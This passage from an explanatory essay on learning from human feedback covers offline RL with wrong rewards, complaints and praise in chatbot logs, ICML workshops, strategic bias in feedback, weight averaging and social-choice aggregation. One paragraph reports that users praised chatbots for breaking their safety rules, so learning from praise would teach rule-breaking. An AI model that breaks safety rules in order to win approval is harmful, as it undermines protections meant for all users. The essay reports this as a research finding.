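They proved more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the rewards it is given, subject to staying within the recorded data in the long run. The result is good if the rewards are right, or if every way of staying within that data is good.

The second condition often fails. All runs of a simulated cheetah lasted 1,000 steps, so their length carried no information, and training with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitating the recorded behaviour. Good rewards also mattered more when the recorded behaviour was more varied, because it included more ways to stay upright while performing badly. The algorithm matters too, as CQL's results show. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 systems in all, using five algorithms, and found that the effect was common but far from universal.

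This is a problem for research on learning rewards from people, because a robot may walk well after training on a learned reward even if the reward contributed nothing. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown had seen a similar effect while building benchmarks for preference-based reward learning. They recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a check. They also point out that a system that stays close to its data will reproduce the prejudices in it, and that changing the rewards may not correct them.

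### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Chatbots receive implicit feedback whenever users reply. For example, a user who asks "could you label the y-axis?" reveals what was wrong with the chart. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined how common such replies are and whether a model can learn from them. They presented the work as a poster at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, which Dragan co-organised.

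In 30 of 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT use, the user's second message contained feedback. Most of the feedback was negative. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations to find feedback, it caught only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. In a second collection, LMSYS, many of the users who praised a response were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and were encouraging it for complying. A system that learned from praise alone would learn to break those rules more often. The independence assumption of interaction-grounded learning also fails here, because the meaning of "great job" depends on what the user asked for.

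Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained small models on the rewrites. One of these models, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when the rewrites used WildChat complaints, up from 6.38 when they did not. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaints lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it had scored before this training.

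Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely. Consistent with this, a reward model given only the original request preferred the rewrite made with the complaint just 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint. One user's follow-up request is often not what another user with the same question would want.

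*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) addresses this variety between people by combining explicit and implicit feedback. Its reward model infers a person's preferences from a few of their comparisons, without retraining. The paper shows that a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a systematic error at this task even in the limit, but can adapt to unfamiliar preferences if it is also given the time the person took over each choice. This is probably because people hesitate when two options are close, so the time taken gives some idea of how strong the preference is.

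### Overlap with the preference workshop

A timed comparison would have suited either of the 2023 workshops, and their programmes did overlap. *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, by Wenhao Zhan and colleagues, appeared at both. It is about choosing which questions to ask people, whose answers are explicit feedback. Knox presented his work on regret at the preference workshop and his work on faces at the implicit feedback workshop. Two organisers of the preference workshop, Aadirupa Saha and Branislav Kveton, co-authored papers at the implicit feedback workshop.

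At least seven of the 38 papers on 29 July mention preferences or reinforcement learning from human feedback in their titles. Only one title names a bodily signal, eye gaze, and only one contains the phrase "implicit human feedback". Implicit feedback, the workshop's stated subject, was thus more prominent in Knox's and Mineiro's talks than in the papers, many of which were about interactive learning in general.

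## From Honolulu to the 2024 workshop on models of human feedback, and after

On 26 July 2024, a year after the Honolulu workshops, ICML hosted the workshop "Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment" in Vienna. The organisers called current assumptions about what human feedback means "highly questionable" and complained that alignment researchers had mostly neglected them. For example, according to the workshop's ICML website, researchers typically assume that a person acts rationally, that feedback is unbiased, and that everyone gives similar feedback and holds similar opinions.

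The invited speakers were Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University and David Lindner of Google DeepMind. Sikchi circulated the call for papers in May (*CfP*, 2024). It shared several topics with the 2023 preference workshop, including social choice, robotics and assortment selection. It also listed AI safety, bounded rationality (how people decide with limited time and knowledge) and the effort people put into decisions.

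### The people

Five of the seven organisers in Vienna had organised a Honolulu workshop or had a paper at one. The other two were Constantin Rothkopf of TU Darmstadt and Lirong Xia of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The table also includes a 2024 speaker and an organiser of the 2025 edition.

| Person | July 2023 | Later workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Aadirupa Saha | Organiser, 28 July; co-author, 29 July | Organiser, 2024 |
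| Thomas Kleine Buening | Co-author, 29 July | Organiser, 2024 and 2025 |
| Christos Dimitrakakis | Co-author, 29 July | Organiser, 2024 |
| Scott Niekum | Co-author of two papers, 28 July | Organiser, 2024 |
| Harshit Sikchi | Co-author, 28 July | Organiser, 2024 |
| David Lindner | Co-author, 29 July | Speaker, 2024 |
| Anca Dragan | Organiser, 29 July; co-author, 28 July | Organiser, 2025 |

Saha is the only person who organised both a 2023 workshop and the 2024 one. She, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis had already co-written a paper about clickbait, which ICML lists as a poster on 29 July. Niekum and Sikchi co-wrote a paper at the preference workshop.

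This overlap is weak evidence that one workshop grew out of the other, because few researchers work on learning from human feedback and they meet often. The 2024 organisers didn't present their workshop as a sequel to either Honolulu event, although the 2025 organisers called theirs a second edition.

Two events in December 2023 also brought some of these researchers together. In New Orleans on 11 December, Saha and Gopalan used their tutorial to encourage collaboration between researchers in bandits, social choice, econometrics and robotics, much the same mix as at Saha's July workshop. A few days earlier, Vincent Conitzer, who had spoken at that workshop, ran a meeting in Berkeley on social choice and AI safety with Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. SC4AI'23 lists Dragan and Nathan Lambert among the participants. Lambert later wrote in Interconnects' *reinventing llm alignment* that he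 "had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" on problems he had been studying in RLHF.

### Are people rational?

The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, so researchers who use it don't assume that people are perfectly rational. In Honolulu, Knox and colleagues, including Niekum, had questioned a different part of the feedback model. They proposed that people judge behaviour by regret, which requires more insight than the usual model assumes people have.

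Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, came closer to the 2024 workshop's concern. They argued that researchers should measure the errors people make in their feedback instead of assuming what they are, and built software for doing so. A participant watches recordings of an AI system's behaviour and can rate them with a slider, drag them into order, correct an action, demonstrate a better one or mark important features. The software converts these responses into one format, from which a reward model can learn. If researchers know the true reward for the task, they can measure how far each type of feedback departs from it.

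Metz and colleagues expected the quality of feedback to depend on its type, the task and how far training has progressed. They also listed the person's personality, knowledge and mental effort, which are harder to separate. They pointed to two earlier experiments of this kind, with 20 and 27 participants. They contributed the tool and a list of questions to study with it, but did not answer those questions.

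### Is feedback unbiased?

A recommendation platform learns from clicks, but sellers choose the headlines and photographs that attract those clicks. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models sellers who know how the platform learns and respond to it. Each item has a fixed average value μ to people who click on it. Its seller wants as many clicks as possible and chooses the click rate s, the chance that someone who sees the item will click. Both μ and s lie between 0 and 1, and the platform knows neither at the start.

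The platform wants clicks on valuable items but doesn't want descriptions to mislead people. One way to express this is to give it a benefit, each time it shows an item, of

sμ − λ(s − μ)²,

where λ sets the penalty for a mismatch. With λ = 5, the ideal click rate is 1.1 times the item's value. For an item worth 0.8 that is 0.88, which gives the platform a benefit of 0.672. If the seller exaggerates until everyone clicks, the benefit falls to 0.6.

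Better data alone won't solve this. Suppose the platform knows every value and click rate, and the second-best item is worth 0.7. If the platform always shows the most valuable item, that item's seller can raise its click rate to 1 without losing anything. Choosing the item with the largest benefit doesn't help either, because the second-best item's benefit is at most 0.51. Under both rules the platform loses 0.072 in every round.

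Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore added a threat to a standard bandit algorithm.

1. For each item, the platform keeps a range of plausible click rates and a range of plausible values, which narrow as data come in.
2. In each round it shows the remaining item with the highest plausible value.
3. If an item's click rate is clearly too high or too low for every plausible value, the platform never shows the item again.
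4. If it has removed every item, it chooses among all of them at random for the remaining rounds.

A seller who exaggerates now risks being removed and losing all future clicks, while one who chooses the ideal click rate is very unlikely to be removed. Sellers can still exaggerate slightly without the platform knowing for sure. The seller of the best item has the least room to do so, because the platform shows that item often and so measures its click rate precisely. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that if no seller can gain by changing only their own strategy, the platform's total loss grows roughly with √(KT), for K items and T rounds. No method can do much better in the worst case.

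Another simulation had four sellers adjust their click rates gradually over 20 periods of 50,000 rounds. With the new algorithm, the best item's seller settled near the ideal rate, and the others exaggerated more. With the standard algorithm, all four stayed close to a click rate of 1. The new algorithm did worse than the standard one at first, because it removed the exaggerating sellers and had to choose at random. In the model, sellers commit to a click rate before each run, and the paper leaves open what happens if they can change it midway.

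The paper thus rejects the assumption that feedback is unbiased, but the sellers are the ones who distort it, while the people who click have no strategy. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that people who rate a chatbot's answers could also distort their feedback strategically. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 the rater wants. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so the rater has no reason to lie. No such fix exists for choosing between options in general, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes.

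### Do people want the same thing?

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which was on the programme of both Honolulu workshops, started from the view that one model can't suit everyone. It aimed to let users choose their own balance between competing goals, such as completeness and factual accuracy in summaries. The standard approach trains a model on a fixed mix of the rewards for these goals, so each new mix needs another training run.

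Rame and colleagues mixed the trained models instead. They trained two copies of the same starting model, one on each reward, and then averaged the copies' weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. For a mixture of 70% of the first copy and 30% of the second, a weight of 0.10 in the first and 0.20 in the second becomes 0.13. After just two training runs, a user can choose any mixture of the two copies.

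It is surprising that this works, since a network's behaviour isn't a simple function of its weights. Rame and colleagues' explanation is that copies trained from the same starting point stay close together, so the points between them are usually good models too. They prove that the method is close to optimal in a simplified setting, but otherwise rely on experiments.

In those experiments, the mixtures scored better on each reward than a straight line between the two copies' scores would predict. They also came close to models trained separately for each proportion. One measure is the area by which a set of trade-offs falls short of an ideal point, so smaller is better. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the area for news summaries was 0.367 for the mixed models and 0.340 for separate training. For Reddit summaries, the mixed models did better, at 1.176 compared with 1.186. In image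 generation, with two reward models for different aesthetic tastes, adding 10% or 20% of the second copy to the first improved both scores.

None of the experiments tested disagreement between actual groups of people. The rewards stood for different criteria or came from different reward models, and in the chatbot experiment all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. The guarantee covers only users whose preferences are a weighted average of the rewards used in training. Rame and colleagues warned that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and polarise public debate. A developer who has to give everyone the same model still has to decide whose preferences that model will follow.

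### 51 people against 49

Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers already decide, without noticing, how to combine raters' conflicting preferences. Fitting one reward function to all the raters' comparisons combines them by some rule that nobody has openly chosen. Their paper appeared at the main ICML conference in 2024 and drew on discussions at the Berkeley workshop.

Suppose 100 people rank three answers to a question from best to worst, with 51 ranking them A, B, C and the other 49 ranking them B, C, A. The last column shows the prediction of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices, with each pair compared equally often.

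| Comparison | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 51% | 33% |
| A preferred to C | 51% | 69% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both of the others by majority vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the higher Borda score, since its win rates add up to 1.49 (0.49 + 1.00) and A's to 1.02. The fitted model also gives B a utility 0.71 higher than A's, and so predicts that two thirds of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do.

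*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Procaccia, gives a proof that such a fit always ranks options by their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give each answer any number. In the best fit, each option's predicted win rates must then add up to the same total as its actual ones. The predicted win rates for B are 67% and 82%, which add up to 1.49, just like the actual ones, even though both predictions are wrong.

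Training can turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in behaviour. When β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.71 multiplies the odds of producing B instead of A by about 1,200. The chatbot would then almost always answer B to a question on which people are nearly evenly split.

B isn't a bad choice, though. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. But the outcome depends on details that few people would regard as political. A would have won if nobody had offered C, which no one ranks first. A would also have won if the developer had first replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent developers do this, treating the minority's votes as noise.

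Conitzer and colleagues would make the choice explicit. In one proposal, several people rank the same answers, and a stated voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model is trained on them. In another, a model learns to predict each person's ratings from that person's characteristics. The developer then uses it to simulate the ratings of a representative sample of the public and combines them.

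Someone still has to choose the voting rule, and that choice can change the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules pick three different winners. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that no rule is perfect. With three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options without regard to the others must let one person dictate the result.

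Of the three assumptions, this one has the clearest connection to Honolulu. The preference workshop's call for papers listed social choice theory, and Conitzer spoke there. Wang and colleagues replaced a single reward with the von Neumann winner, which is A in this example. But researchers had applied the same ideas to dueling bandits years earlier, and Conitzer and colleagues trace their paper to Berkeley. The workshop is better described as an early meeting place for this work than as its source.

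### The 2025 workshop and ICML 2026

The second edition took place in Vancouver on 18 July 2025. Its ICML website repeated word for word the criticism about rational, unbiased and similar people. Kleine Buening was the only organiser to return, and Dragan was one of five new ones. Kleine Buening (2025), in *[CfP] ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, added a question about learning from synthetic feedback, in which AI systems take the place of human judges.

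Much of the programme was about differences between people. At least six of the papers ICML lists have a form of "personalisation" in their titles, and Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington spoke on the same subject. In *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different views, not because some have made mistakes. She also proposed a way to decide which comparisons need a human judge and which an AI system can handle. Heitzig and Holliday, two of the Berkeley organisers, worked with 20 others on a paper about richer models of human values. Heitzig, Holliday and Conitzer also continued their own series, with SC4AI'25 in Detroit and SC4AI'26e planned for Paris in February 2026.

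ICML 2026 had no third edition. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) does list a workshop on pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI systems that serve people with different values. Another, "RL from World Feedback", seems from its title to be about learning from more than human judgements. The missing third edition is poor evidence that interest had faded, because the chairs had 247 proposals for 44 places and sometimes preferred to give a new group a chance at a familiar topic.

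### Do annotators have preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position*, a position paper at the same conference, that some of the answers annotators give don't reflect any preference, so it makes little sense to ask how to combine them. Most of this work had not questioned whether the answers reflect preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers to the same question months apart can be almost unrelated. In other cases people form a view on the spot that depends on the question's wording. They may also understand a word such as "helpful" differently, which is a fault in the question.

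Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two public datasets by finding pairs of similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

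They then classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot and 4 a mistake in doing the task. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to human feedback as a whole.

Such errors would average out over many raters if they were random. In PluriHarms they did not look random, because the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent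 raters would produce a better reward model.

Both analyses used numerical scores, which the preference workshop's organisers had considered less reliable than comparisons. The problem may therefore be smaller for comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are more worried about questions of value, where opinion is often closely divided. In the example with 100 people, A's majority over B would disappear if two of the 51 had no real opinion.
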